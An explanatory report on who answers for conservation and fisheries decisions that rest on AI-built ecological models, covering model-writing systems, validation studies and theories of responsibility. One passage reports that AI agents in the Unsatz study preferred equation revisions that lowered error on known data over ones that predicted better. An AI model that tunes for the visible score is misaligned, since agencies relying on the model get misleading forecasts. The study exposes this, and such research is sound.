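# Accountability for Conservation and Natural-Resource Decisions Based on AI-Built Ecological Models

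## How ecological models reach decision-makers, and where AI enters

Government agencies rely on ecological models when they set catch limits, cull pests, protect habitat and approve building projects. An ecological model is a set of equations or a computer program that represents how populations, habitats or ecosystems change. Artificial intelligence (AI) now builds, runs or interprets some of these models. This complicates accountability, which is the duty of a person or body to explain and justify its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An official who closes a fishery based on a model has always had to answer for the closure, but if an AI system wrote the model, it is less clear who can explain the model's part in the decision. The answer depends largely on whether the AI built, ran or interpreted the model.

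### Four kinds of model

The simplest ecological models fit on one line. The logistic growth model gives next year's population as

N(t+1) = N(t) + r·N(t)·(1 − N(t)/K)

where N(t) is the number of animals this year, r is their growth rate when they are few, and K is the number that the habitat can support. The form of the equation is the model's structure, and r and K are its parameters. Someone has to choose the structure (should it include a predator?) and estimate the parameters from data. Larger models involve the same two jobs many times over.

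A population model tracks the numbers of a single species. US duck hunting depends on such models, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season* sets out the analyses and decision protocols behind the season's rules. Ducks Unlimited, a hunters' conservation group, reports in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook* that current harvests are still sustainable according to the models.

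A species distribution model maps where a species is likely to occur, given conditions such as depth, temperature or distance from shore. Managers of Australia's Great Barrier Reef use a similar model. *Modelling irruptive species with hybrid machine learning*, by Stewart, Matthews and colleagues, describes this machine-learned map of recent outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral and whose numbers can increase sharply within two years.

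A fish stock assessment combines data on abundance, biology and catch to estimate how many fish remain in a stock and how heavily the fleet is fishing them. An assessment of red snapper off the southeastern United States is under way, using data up to 2024, according to the South Carolina Sea Grant Consortium's *Science to Management Process*. The US fisheries agency manages more than 500 stocks but completes only about 200 assessments a year. NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) describes the models used in assessments as approximations of nature.

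A whole-ecosystem model represents several species and the feeding links between them. One reduced version, NWACS-MICE, covers Atlantic menhaden (a small fish) and the larger animals that eat it. In that model, striped bass was the predator most sensitive to menhaden fishing, so managers chose a menhaden target that would leave enough food for striped bass. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *ASMFC Atlantic Menhaden Board Reduces 2026 TAC by 20%* gives the resulting 2026 catch limit as 186,840 metric tons, down from 233,550.

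### From survey to decision

US federal fisheries follow a written procedure for turning data into rules. *NOAA Fisheries Framework for Determining that Stock Status Determinations and Catch Specifications* (Methot, 2019) lays out the steps, and the agency renewed it in April 2026 with minor edits.

Survey ships, observers on fishing boats and dockside samplers collect the data for a stock assessment. Scientists draft the assessment under terms of reference, which set what the analysis may change and which decisions it must support. Peer reviewers judge the science but not the catch recommendation. After the scientists revise their draft, a scientific committee recommends a ceiling on the catch. If the committee disagrees with the reviewers, it must publish a report explaining why. A regional council of managers then proposes the annual limit, which cannot exceed the committee's ceiling.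 When NOAA Fisheries approves the limit, it certifies that the limit rests on the best scientific information available, as the law requires. The agency keeps final responsibility, however much advice it takes. Assessments from outside the agency must meet the same terms of reference, and this will apply to AI-built assessments once outside developers start to supply them.

The menhaden decision shows how much this kind of process leaves to judgment. In October 2025 the commission's scientists sent its management board a memo, *Stock Projections to Inform 2026-2028 Total Allowable Catch Levels*. The estimated weight of menhaden along the coast had fallen 37% since 2022, but WHRO (2025), a Virginia public broadcaster, reported that the drop largely reflected changes in the analysis, including updated science on how many menhaden die of natural causes. Some recreational and conservation groups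 wanted the catch cut by more than half. The board cut it by a fifth and set a limit for one year instead of three because of continuing uncertainty in the new ecosystem model, according to National Fisherman's *NEFSA pushes back after ASMFC approves 20 percent menhaden quota cut*.

The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program* decides which reefs its boats will visit. It chooses 200 to 250 of more than 3,000 reefs each year, using starfish surveys, model predictions, tourism data and practical knowledge of each site. The Authority reported that more than 50 managers, scientists, vessel operators and tourism partners met in Cairns in March 2026 to review field reports and model predictions for the coming year's work plan. Six vessels then carry out the plan. At each reef, a boat tows a snorkeller who counts starfish and records the state of the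 coral (a "manta tow"), and divers inject the starfish they find with vinegar or ox bile. Their records become data for the next round of modelling, so an early mistake about where to look can also affect the next model.

### Five places for AI

AI can enter at the first step, identifying species in raw data. The Kenyan charity Save the Elephants had roughly 200,000 images from an aerial survey of the country's largest protected area, and nine people took nine months to review them. AI models can now do a similar analysis in hours, the charity's chief executive told Reuters, and the work showed that human surveys had been missing about a third of the elephants and three-quarters of the oryx (AsiaOne, *Environmental groups embrace AI, even as they warn of data center impacts*, 2026). People still plan the flights, supply labelled examples, check for errors and decide what the new counts mean.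 If an analyst added the new counts to the old series without adjustment, the oryx population would appear to quadruple even if it had not changed.

Later in the process, AI can learn to forecast, which means predicting what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. Stewart and colleagues' starfish model estimates whether each reef will have an outbreak in the coming year. It combines many small decision trees, each trained on the errors of the trees before it, and uses almost 100 predictors, including simulations of how larvae drift between reefs. The software found the patterns, but the researchers made and recorded several choices about how to train and use it. Outbreaks made up 14% of the records used to fit and tune the model, so the team gave each one 50 times the weight of a non-outbreak. They also lowered the cutoff for calling an outbreak from 0.5 to 0.45 because the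 model had been predicting too few.

In a simulated programme using survey data from 2021 to 2025, 38 of the first 100 reefs selected using Stewart and colleagues' model had outbreaks, compared with 15 for an updated version of managers' current model. At the 0.45 cutoff, Stewart and colleagues' model still missed more than half of the outbreaks in those years, and more than half of its outbreak predictions were wrong. Managers would have to decide how much to trust the ranking and what else to weigh against it.

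AI can also write the model itself. *Marine Ecosystem Modelling with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Spillias, Trebilco and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reported that generative AI could build, parameterise and calibrate models of the starfish population when given effective prompts. The team's AIME framework combines a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with an automated search for equations that fit the data. A companion framework assembles food webs. People choose the data, write the prompts and judge whether the result makes ecological sense. An AI-built model is one in which an AI system produced all or most of the equations, parameters or code, so the term covers learned forecasts as well as machine-written equations.

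Recommending an action, unlike forecasting, requires a goal. In *Leveraging Sparse Observations to Predict Species Abundance Across Space and Time*, Islam, Fletcher and colleagues trained a neural network on past cull records to estimate starfish numbers at individual dive sites and rank the sites for culling. In simulation, crews who followed the ranking removed 20% more starfish over a year than crews who relied on manta tows. Nobody has yet used the ranking to send out a vessel. People chose the goal of clearing the densest sites first, and they would also have to decide when another aim, such as protecting a reef that tourists visit, should override it. A simpler system already in use in Cambodia leaves community forest patrols to decide whether to go to the places it flags. Conservation International uses AI to assess satellite hotspots and alert the patrols to possible fires, according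 to AsiaOne.

Finally, AI can draft the assessment that an official reads, though the evidence for this use is thinner. *Situating AI in Environmental Science*, by Makhlouf, Leiker and other practitioners from universities, government, a nonprofit and a consultancy, describes AI tools as well suited to permitting paperwork, environmental impact documents and summaries of long reports. It discusses the practice in general terms and does not follow one document through to a decision. Staff remain responsible for checking that the text is accurate and fits the local rules. That check matters even when the ecological model is sound, because a summary can omit a caveat that would have changed the official's mind.

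### An invented reef agency

Suppose an AI-built model forecasts an outbreak of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef, and a reef agency with a control vessel ready must decide whether to send it. The vessel cannot work anywhere else while it is there, but if the agency does not send it and the forecast is right, the starfish will eat coral that divers might have saved.

An AI developer supplied the system that wrote the model. The developer knows how the system works but may never have seen the reef. The data came from survey teams who counted starfish and from bodies that provide temperature and ocean-current records. An agency modeller gave the system its instructions, ran the finished model and passed on the forecast. A scientific panel reviewed the model and advised the agency on whether to rely on it. The signing officer has the legal power to dispatch the vessel and will probably read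 a short assessment, not the code. The minister answers to parliament for the agency but took no part in the technical work.

With so many contributors, it may be hard to find anyone responsible for the outcome. This is known as the problem of many hands. The developer and the agency modeller can also be the same person. For example, Samuel Matthews, who led the work on the outbreak map that Great Barrier Reef managers use and co-authored the newer forecast, lists the park authority as one of his affiliations.

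### What is new

Agencies used computer models long before generative AI, and officials have often approved models they could not have built themselves. One change is that models can now be built faster. *Marine ecosystem modelling with generative AI* (Spillias, 2025) describes conventional ecosystem modelling as slow and dependent on experts, and reports that AIME cuts development time dramatically. Faster modelling does not automatically make review faster. Makhlouf and colleagues expect greater research output to put more strain on peer review, and an agency's scientific panel could face the same pressure if models arrive faster than its members can read them.

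AI is also changing who builds ecological models. *An AI-Supported Platform for Marine Ecosystem Modelling* (Spillias, 2026) presents a desktop application in which a language model helps users turn their knowledge of a local ecosystem into model parameters. It is meant for people who know their own waters well but cannot get a specialist modeller when they need one. This is a gain, because local knowledge often never gets into a model. But Makhlouf and colleagues warn that errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when researchers use AI to run analyses beyond their own expertise. The application does record the source and justification for each parameter, which gives reviewers a starting point for checking the model.

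The most important change for accountability is that a model can now contain choices that no person made. The change is partly one of degree, since no one picked the individual splits in the starfish forecast's decision trees either. But its authors did pick the 0.45 cutoff, and anyone who doubts it can ask them why. When the menhaden estimate fell by 37%, the commission's staff could point to the changes in their analysis. A modeller who inherits a machine-written equation may find a term that fits the data well but have nobody to ask why it is there.

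## How AI builds an ecological model, and how such models have been tested

When AI writes an equation, an automated search can add a term that no person chose because the term improves the fit. AIME, the CSIRO system that writes ecological models, uses this kind of search. Before an agency can rely on a model that fits well, the model also needs validation, which means testing it against data or expert knowledge that was not used to build it. Researchers have validated only a few AI-built ecological models so far, and some of their tests were much harder to pass than others.

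### Equations by trial and revision

AIME starts from time series, such as yearly records of starfish numbers and coral cover on a reef. A language model writes a candidate set of equations as computer code. For starfish and coral, a simple candidate might be

C(t+1) = C(t) + g·C(t)·(1 − C(t)/K) − a·C(t)·S(t)

S(t+1) = S(t) + e·a·C(t)·S(t) − m·S(t)

where C is coral cover and S is the number of starfish. Coral grows at rate g towards a maximum K. Starfish eat it at rate a, turn what they eat into new starfish with efficiency e, and die at rate m.

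A numerical routine then adjusts the five parameters until the model's curves lie as close as possible to the records. The larger the remaining distance, the worse the candidate scores. The system keeps the best candidates, and the language model revises them. If the modelled starfish die off too slowly once the coral has gone, for example, a revision might add a term for starvation. The revised candidates go through the same fitting and scoring, and the cycle repeats over many generations. Computer scientists call this kind of search evolutionary optimisation.

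Spillias and colleagues use generative AI to write "models of intermediate complexity", which represent only the key ecological processes, in equations that an ecologist can read. A reviewer can check, for example, whether the starvation term makes starfish starve at a realistic rate. A good fit alone is weaker evidence, because a search through hundreds of candidate models will turn up some that fit well by luck. The best candidate's score on the data used in the search is therefore likely to overstate its accuracy.

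The 2025 preprint on AIME, *Data-Driven Discovery of Mechanistic Ecosystem Models with LLMs*, reports two tests. One used a standard plankton model, in which nutrients feed phytoplankton (drifting algae) and zooplankton (tiny drifting animals) eat the algae. Ecologists already knew the relationships in this model, so the researchers could check AIME's equations against them. AIME's best models showed "almost perfect recovery" of the known dynamics and predicted the data well.

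The other test used crown-of-thorns starfish, for which nobody has the true equations, so the researchers compared AIME's models with models built by human experts. AIME's best models "approached" the expert ones in capturing outbreaks and made strong predictions on data not used to fit them. This is impressive for a process that needs far less specialist time, but the experts' models were still somewhat better. Both tests report results for the best models AIME produced. An agency working on a new ecosystem would have no right answer to check the models against, and would have to choose one by score.

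### Food webs, and why one run is not enough

CSIRO's companion system, SPELL, builds the food web that a whole-ecosystem model needs. It retrieves a list of the species in a region, and a language model sorts them into functional groups, which are sets of species with similar ecological roles. SPELL then collects feeding records from databases such as FishBase, plus any local documents the user supplies. The language model uses these to estimate what share of each group's diet comes from each of the other groups. The resulting table, called a diet matrix, is a starting point for calibrating the full model.

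*AI-Driven Knowledge Synthesis for Food Web Parameterisation*, the preprint on SPELL, describes repeated runs for four Australian marine regions. The runs agreed on more than 99.7% of the species groupings. They agreed much less about who eats whom. Only 51–59% of feeding links had a stability score above 0.7, the researchers' mark for high stability. (The range is a share of links, so it does not mean that each diet was 51–59% correct.)

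The researchers also compared SPELL's output with a food web that experts had built for the Great Australian Bight, off the country's south coast. SPELL's group assignments were at least partly correct in 92.6% of cases, and it found 82% of the experts' feeding links, a figure Spillias later gave as 85%. About 80% of the diet shares were within 20 percentage points of the experts' values. That tolerance is generous for small shares. If experts put a prey at 5% of a predator's diet, an estimate of 24% would fall within it. SPELL did worst on seabed organisms, parasites and animals whose feeding varies, and the preprint concludes that experts still need to review the details.

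Someone who sees only one run gets a complete table in which the stable and unstable links look the same. For example, a small fish might make up 10% of a predator's diet in one run and 35% in the next. A manager with the first table might conclude that fishing for the small fish would barely affect the predator, while a manager with the second might cut the catch. Managers used a link of this kind, between striped bass and menhaden, to help set the Atlantic menhaden target.

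Repeating the run is a quick remedy, since SPELL cuts the work from months to hours. An agency could ask for ten runs and compare how much they differ on the links that matter to its decision. This would reveal only random error. If the underlying database is wrong about a diet, all ten runs could repeat the error.

### A forecast learned from surveys

Stewart and colleagues' starfish forecast has no short set of equations for an ecologist to inspect. Its decision trees learned from survey records which conditions tend to come before an outbreak. The exception is the "hybrid" part, where the researchers supplied some of the biology themselves. They estimated the larvae arriving at a reef r as

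larvae(r) = (1/a(r)) · Σ a(m)·p(m)·c(m,r)

where the sum runs over all source reefs m. Here a is a reef's perimeter, p is its starfish density, and c is the probability that a larva from reef m settles on reef r. The values of c come from simulations of ocean currents and larval biology. Without them, the software would have had to infer almost 15 million connections between reefs from 2,422 survey records in its training set.

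Stewart and colleagues split their data by time, which suits a forecasting model. They trained the model on data from 1991–2017, tuned it on 2018–2020 and tested it on 2021–2025. Machine-learning researchers call the tuning data a "validation set", although tuning is part of building the model. For each test year, they retrained the model on all the data up to that year, as an agency would.

The researchers judged the forecast mainly by the simulated control programme, which visited reefs in order of predicted risk. They also used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outbreak reef gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reef without an outbreak. Random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The forecast reached 0.79 on the test years, against 0.71 for the updated version of managers' current model. It had reached 0.91 on the tuning years, which the researchers warn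 is an overestimate. Outbreaks made up only about 4% of observations in the test years, so 100 random visits would have found about four outbreak reefs, compared with 38 in the model's first 100.

Simply ranking reefs by the starfish density seen in the previous two years gave a slightly higher AUC, 0.83. But that method works only on surveyed reefs, and about 80% of the reefs in the Great Barrier Reef have no manta-tow data. The uneven surveys could also have made the forecast look too good, because 70% of the reefs used to train and test it had at least two years of surveys, compared with 15% of all reefs. The researchers therefore hid most of the long-term survey summaries from the model during training and testing, so that it could not rely on information that most reefs lack. Even so, its AUC fell to 0.65 in the far north and far south, where surveys are sparse and agencies would most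 need a forecast.

The model's score is also not an ordinary probability, because Stewart and colleagues gave outbreaks extra weight in training and moved the cutoff. They call the output "outbreak potential" for this reason. A score of 0.45 does not mean a 45% chance of an outbreak, and the difference matters when the agency weighs the cost of a wasted trip.

The simulated programme is the most useful validation result for managers because its task was close to the real one. But it left out the economic and ecological value of each reef, which managers also consider.

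### Agents that do the whole job

AIME and SPELL each automate part of the modelling process. An AI agent can attempt the whole process by writing code, running it, reading the error messages, trying again and producing a report. In *Collaborative intelligence for modelling marine social-ecological systems* (2023), Spillias set out to learn which modelling steps to automate and where human decisions remain critical, and tests of agents now offer a partial answer.

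The Seascapemodels blog post *AI agents can create convincing ecological models* (2026), written by one of the researchers, describes an experiment that Brown and colleagues published in *Fish and Fisheries*. Four AI models each attempted three tasks ten times. The tasks were to relate fish abundance to coral habitat, fit a fish growth curve, and calculate yield per recruit, which is the catch to expect from each young fish that joins a stock. Accuracy varied substantially from run to run, even though the agents had several-page specification sheets.

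Some of the errors were hard to see. In the yield calculation, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the first age class after the researchers had told them not to. At a natural mortality rate of 0.2 a year, about 82% of fish survive each year, so one extra year of deaths at the start would make the estimated catch about 18% too low, in a report that otherwise looked finished. None of the agents checked the habitat data for collinearity, which occurs when predictors rise and fall together so that a model cannot separate their effects. The researchers had left this standard check out of the instructions on purpose, and the predictors were strongly collinear.

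These were 2025 models, and newer agents can do more. *Morpheus.AI* (2026) paired agents with a simulator of living tissue and asked them to build models from fifteen benchmark studies. With the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, agents that could run their simulations scored 0.83–0.86 out of 1 on study-specific criteria. They took under two hours and cost less than $4 a model. Agents that could write the model but not run it scored 0.55. The comparison suggests, at least for tissue models, that much of an agent's skill comes from seeing and repairing its own failures. Running the code would not expose a missing collinearity check, though, because the omission produces no error message.

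Water-supply forecasters already use AI agents, with different divisions of work between people and agents. For *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI* (2026), researchers defined the task and the measure of success. An AI assistant then gathered data and studied earlier methods under human guidance, and another agent repeatedly rewrote the forecasting code to improve its score. The researchers reserved 2021–2025 for testing. The system in *Predictors and Orchestrators* (2026) gives its agents less freedom. Five agents run weekly forecasts for Comal Springs and a monitoring well in Texas, but they cannot change the operational thresholds or the rule for selecting the best model, so anyone investigating a bad forecast can rule out an agent having changed the threshold.

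Other tools leave a person in control but require less expertise. In the desktop application that Spillias presented in 2026, a user marks out a study region, supplies or generates maps and selects the groups of organisms to include. The application runs on CORSA, a food-web framework with more than 29 modules for processes such as nutrient cycling and human pressures. Spillias demonstrated it on Australian shelf ecosystems, but that does not show how often a non-specialist would produce a sound model. Seascapemodels advises users to specify the algorithms in detail and to check what the agent fails to check. A non-specialist would struggle to do either, so the application's guidance would have to supply those checks. A sensible trial would compare models built by local users with experts' models of the same waters.

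### Different models that fit equally well

Even a flawless run may not find the right model, because the data may not single one out. Take a starfish population that grows by 50% a year. If b is the yearly births per starfish and d is the yearly deaths, then

N(t+1) = N(t)·(1 + b − d)

Births of 0.9 and deaths of 0.4 fit the counts perfectly, but so do births of 0.6 and deaths of 0.1, and further counts can't distinguish between them. If an agency found a treatment that halved births, the population would grow by 5% a year under the first set of values and by 20% under the second. After five years, there would be 28% more starfish in the first case and about two and a half times as many in the second. The agency would need to measure births or deaths separately to know which to expect.

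*Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this problem applies generally when researchers use complex models to infer mechanisms from observational data. Many incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same observations, so neither good predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that a model has found the real one. The paper argues that language models are especially risky here because they tend to reduce many possible explanations to far fewer. An official who receives a single fluent explanation cannot tell from it that there were others.

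An experiment on El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, shows the same thing with real data. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI systems six hours each to build a simple model from observations for 1980–2014. Six of these models scored higher than a published model on hidden tests, which included forecasts for 2015–2024. The best scored 0.515, compared with 0.378 for the published model, although the published model reproduced the long-run statistics best.

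Scientists disagree about why warm events get stronger than cold ones. The ocean and atmosphere may respond to each other nonlinearly, or random disturbances may grow larger in some states than in others. The task description included neither explanation. When Zhang and colleagues simplified the nine strongest models, each was compatible with one of the two, but the tests could not determine which explanation was right.

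The agents had added components to the models during development and never removed them. The researchers deleted groups of terms, refitted what was left and scored the smaller models again. After they removed all the nonlinear terms outside the random part of the top model, its score rose from 0.515 to 0.542. The same method could help a modeller who takes over a starfish model containing a term that nobody can explain. If the model performs as well without the term, the modeller can drop it. If performance collapses, the term contributes to the model's performance, though its biological meaning may still be unclear.

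Another option is to keep several models. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the search as sampling from p(m|x), the probability distribution over models m given the observed data x. A language model proposes variations on a group of candidates. The method weights each candidate by how probable it makes the data, copies the better ones and repeats. This produces a collection of plausible models, and an agency could check whether they all recommend sending the vessel.

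In *Unsatz*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) had AI agents investigate 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, including ecology. Of the 230 final models that passed hidden tests, 224 had different terms from the true model, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. These models still predicted well under unfamiliar conditions and interventions. An agency that needs only a forecast could use such a model, but it should be more careful about telling a court or a fishing community that the model's equations explain why a population fell.

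### New conditions and remembered answers

In *Unsatz*, agents chose experiments within a limited budget and proposed equations, and a standard routine estimated the parameters. The researchers then ran hidden tests on each model outside the usual range of conditions, under interventions and over longer periods. These tests were hard because they went beyond the data the agents had seen. Nine language models solved between 21% and 60% of the systems. More data would often not have helped, because in 55% of failures the agent's experiments were sufficient to fit the true equations, but the agent had not proposed those equations.

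A better fit can mislead, as an ecology example from Ji and colleagues shows. Two populations competed through two hidden resources, and each resource fed one population and was depleted by the other. A DeepSeek agent revised its equations until the error on its own data was 76% lower than in its first submission. When the researchers then started both populations above the range the agent had been able to explore, the revised equations' prediction diverged from the true values. They found that agents in general chose revisions that lowered the error on known data over revisions that predicted better.

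An ecosystem can also move outside its known range of conditions. Stewart and colleagues warn that machine learning extrapolates poorly and that climate change is pushing the Great Barrier Reef into unfamiliar states. Partly for this reason, they forecast one year ahead. They think equation-based models, if accurate enough, may be better for longer forecasts or for predicting the effects of a different policy.

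A management action creates new conditions for a model to predict. The starfish forecast ranks reefs by outbreak potential, but the reef agency also wants to know how much coral a visit by a culling vessel would save. The forecast uses past culling as a predictor, and culling across a region contributed more to its accuracy than culling on the reef itself. Stewart and colleagues explain that most reefs in the data had never had a cull, so local culling could account for little of the variation between them. The result therefore does not show that local culls are ineffective. A direct test would compare the model's predictions with outcomes on reefs that vessels visited and on similar reefs that they did not.

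With language models, unlike older modelling software, the answer to a test may already be in the training data. Nutrient–phytoplankton–zooplankton models are standard teaching material, and researchers had published several starfish models before AIME generated its own. AIME may have derived the plankton equations from the data it was given, reproduced them from its training data, or done some of both. Reproduced equations can still be correct, but if they explain AIME's success, the test is a poor guide to how it would perform on an ecosystem that nobody has modelled.

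Researchers can reduce the doubt about whether an AI worked out a model from the data or recalled it from training. Ji and colleagues generated their test systems from private random seeds, and in most fields they discarded any system whose equations matched one of 300 named laws. Zhang and colleagues hid the calendar years from their top agent, and it still built a competitive model, but they ran this check only once. For AIME, a convincing test would use an invented ecosystem with unusual equations, or survey data collected after the language model's training ended.

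Prior knowledge can also be a legitimate advantage. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, agents that held a correct model of one system then solved a related system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Human modellers also borrow from earlier work, and a reviewer can judge the borrowing if the modeller records the source of each part.

### Letting AI judge the models

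If AI produces more models than experts have time to examine, agencies may want AI to help examine them. A single error score is a poor substitute for an expert. Suppose the true starfish density over five years is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. One model predicts the outbreak a year late (0, 0, 0, 10, 0), and another predicts no starfish at all. The usual measure, root mean square error, is 6.3 for the first model and 4.5 for the second, because the late forecast is wrong in two years instead of one. The model that never predicts an outbreak therefore scores better, though many ecologists would prefer the late forecast, at least for understanding how outbreaks work.

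In *LLM-based Evaluation Policy Extraction for Ecological Modeling*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such preferences into written rules. Experts first mark which of two model outputs better matches observations, and do this for many pairs. A formula scores each output on the timing and height of its peaks and on how steeply it rises and falls, with separate scores before, during and after the main growth period. A language model adjusts the weights in the formula until the formula's rankings agree more closely with the experts'. It then uses the record of those adjustments to write readable rules.

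Cheng and colleagues tested the method on data about crop growth and carbon dioxide exchange, and it agreed with expert rankings at least as well as the other measures they tried. Readable rules are useful because users have different priorities. Agronomists care most about the growing season, while climatologists look at changes from year to year. A reef agency could inspect the rules and object that they gave too little weight to early warnings. But the method learns what experts already prefer, so it will also learn their shared blind spots. If the experts judged only how well the curves matched past data, the rules would not show whether a model can predict the effect of a cull.

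Another risk is that an AI judging a model may overlook the same things as the AI that built it. *Morpheus.AI* used a language model to score the agents' simulations. Zhang and colleagues instead relied on numerical tests that the agents could not see. The agents also wrote their own checks, but they had to finish them before modelling and could not change them afterwards. An agency could likewise finalise its tests before a developer delivers the model, including a test on reefs where it has already culled.

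## Who can be held accountable when a model misleads

An ecological model can pass every test an agency sets and still lead the agency to send a vessel to the wrong reef. Tourism operators and members of parliament will then want someone to explain the decision. The person who caused the mistake, the person who deserves blame and the person who owes the explanation may be three different people.

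### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum that can question and judge the actor. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor would only be providing information. These consequences can be informal, as when a minister may have to resign even though no written rule requires it.

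By this definition, an agency that posts its model's code online has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone, since no particular forum has to examine the code. Consultation also differs from accountability, which looks back at what someone did. The people who met in Cairns to discuss the starfish programme were contributing to a plan for the coming year. Accountability can still affect current decisions, because officials who expect questions later will often take more care now.

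The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the word "responsibility" covers several ideas besides accountability. Suppose a snorkeller on a manta tow misses starfish hidden under coral, and the low count leads the model to miss an outbreak. The snorkeller is causally responsible, because the count contributed to the error, but deserves no moral blame if nobody could have seen the starfish, since blame requires a fault such as carelessness. A role also brings duties, so a modeller who skips the required tests has failed in a duty even if the forecast turns out right. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it can fall on an agency when no individual did wrong. The minister may have to account to parliament for the lost coral without having caused the loss, being to blame for it or owing anyone money.

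In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone to blame for a harm should almost always be among those who answer for it, and that the people harmed, or their representatives, should be among those they answer to. They also accept that someone who did not directly cause the harm may have to answer for it because they hold a senior position or can explain what happened.

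A public body usually has to answer to several forums at once. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and calls this the problem of many eyes. Parliament might ask the reef agency why coral died at a famous dive site, while an auditor would ask whether the trip was worth its cost. Other modellers would ask about validation, and dive operators why nobody had listened to them. An answer that satisfies one forum can be useless to another. A high AUC might impress the modellers, for example, but the auditor could not use it to work out what a wasted trip cost.

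### Many hands

A forum that questions an agency may be unable to work out who did what, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens points out that people often leave before their ideas take effect, so an organisation's conduct comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An ecological model can contain both, such as a survey route inherited from a manager who retired decades ago and a default software setting that nobody remembers accepting.

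Bovens describes four ways a forum can hold an organisation or its members accountable. It can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without tracing individuals. It can question the person at the top, who answers for everyone and then questions the staff. It can hold any one member accountable for the whole, though Bovens thinks this is fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet that decides together. Or it can ask each person to answer for their own contribution.

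Individual accountability is the fairest of these because it doesn't punish a statistician for a director's fraud, but it also requires the most information. For a reef agency, it makes sense for the minister and the agency to answer to outsiders, and for individuals to answer for their own work inside the agency. Internal accountability works only if the agency has recorded who chose the data, wrote the prompts, ran the tests and accepted the results.

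In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. One was the problem of "many hands", and another was the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable rather than as anyone's fault. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies Nissenbaum's barriers to a 1980s radiation-therapy machine whose software errors contributed to massive overdoses.

Forecasts make this excuse easier to use, because even a good forecast is sometimes wrong. Stewart and colleagues' starfish model missed more than half of the outbreaks in its test years, so one more miss would be weak evidence of careless work. If the model missed nine in ten, the agency would have good reason to suspect a problem. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers have to define what they expect of a model in order to test its robustness, meaning whether it behaves as expected in unusual conditions.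 If researchers put that definition in writing, a forum could use it to tell an ordinary miss from a faulty model.

Nissenbaum's other two barriers were the computer as scapegoat and ownership without liability. An official who tells a fishing community that "the model closed the fishery" is using the computer as a scapegoat, since a model has no power to close anything. Ownership without liability arises when a company keeps its rights over software but disclaims responsibility for any harm in the terms of service. A reef agency that accepted such terms might be unable to inspect the system or make the developer answer questions about it, so it would have to negotiate those rights before buying.

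### The responsibility-gap argument

Many hands is a problem of finding the responsible person. In Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), the claim is that with machines that learn, there may be no such person to find. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody can adequately predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular case.
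3. So when such a machine causes harm, it may be that nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias accepts this defence, and he thinks the responsibility gap will widen because society will not give up machines like this.

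Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. The designer of a neural network chooses its structure but can learn what it has stored only by testing it. In genetic programming, where programs evolve through variation and selection, the designer "creates a machine that programs itself". AIME uses a closely related method to search for equations.

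#### Does responsibility need control and foresight?

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that people can be answerable for a harm they could not foresee, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the family an answer. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fully met the obligation.

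Kiener applies this to AI and finds an abundance of responsibility, whereas Matthias found a gap. If an engineer's software and an owner's choice of tyres together cause a self-driving car to crash, both people are answerable, and neither can use the other as an excuse. Having more contributors does not weaken each person's duty to answer, though someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty and be the right person to ask first. A brief, honest answer such as "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" could be enough from a blameless driver, but a public agency would also have to give its reasons and accept a forum's judgement.

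Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, object that people often lack control and self-knowledge too. They cite psychological research in which unnoticed cues affected people's choices and people gave reasons that were not the real ones. They acknowledge that some of these findings are disputed. But if responsibility required full knowledge and control, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for much. Vallor and Vierkant favour the view that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them better at acting responsibly in future. For example, a modeller who has to explain why a forecast rested on a single run will probably do several runs next time.

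#### Is the machine really out of control?

Someone who chooses to use a system known to make errors can be held responsible for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted the particular error. Vallor and Vierkant call this the most obvious reply to Matthias. The usual response is that refusing to use unpredictable machines would mean losing their benefits, and Matthias thinks that most people would not accept that loss. But an agency can use the machine and still answer for its choice by showing that it knew the error rate, compared the alternatives and had good reason to expect a better result.

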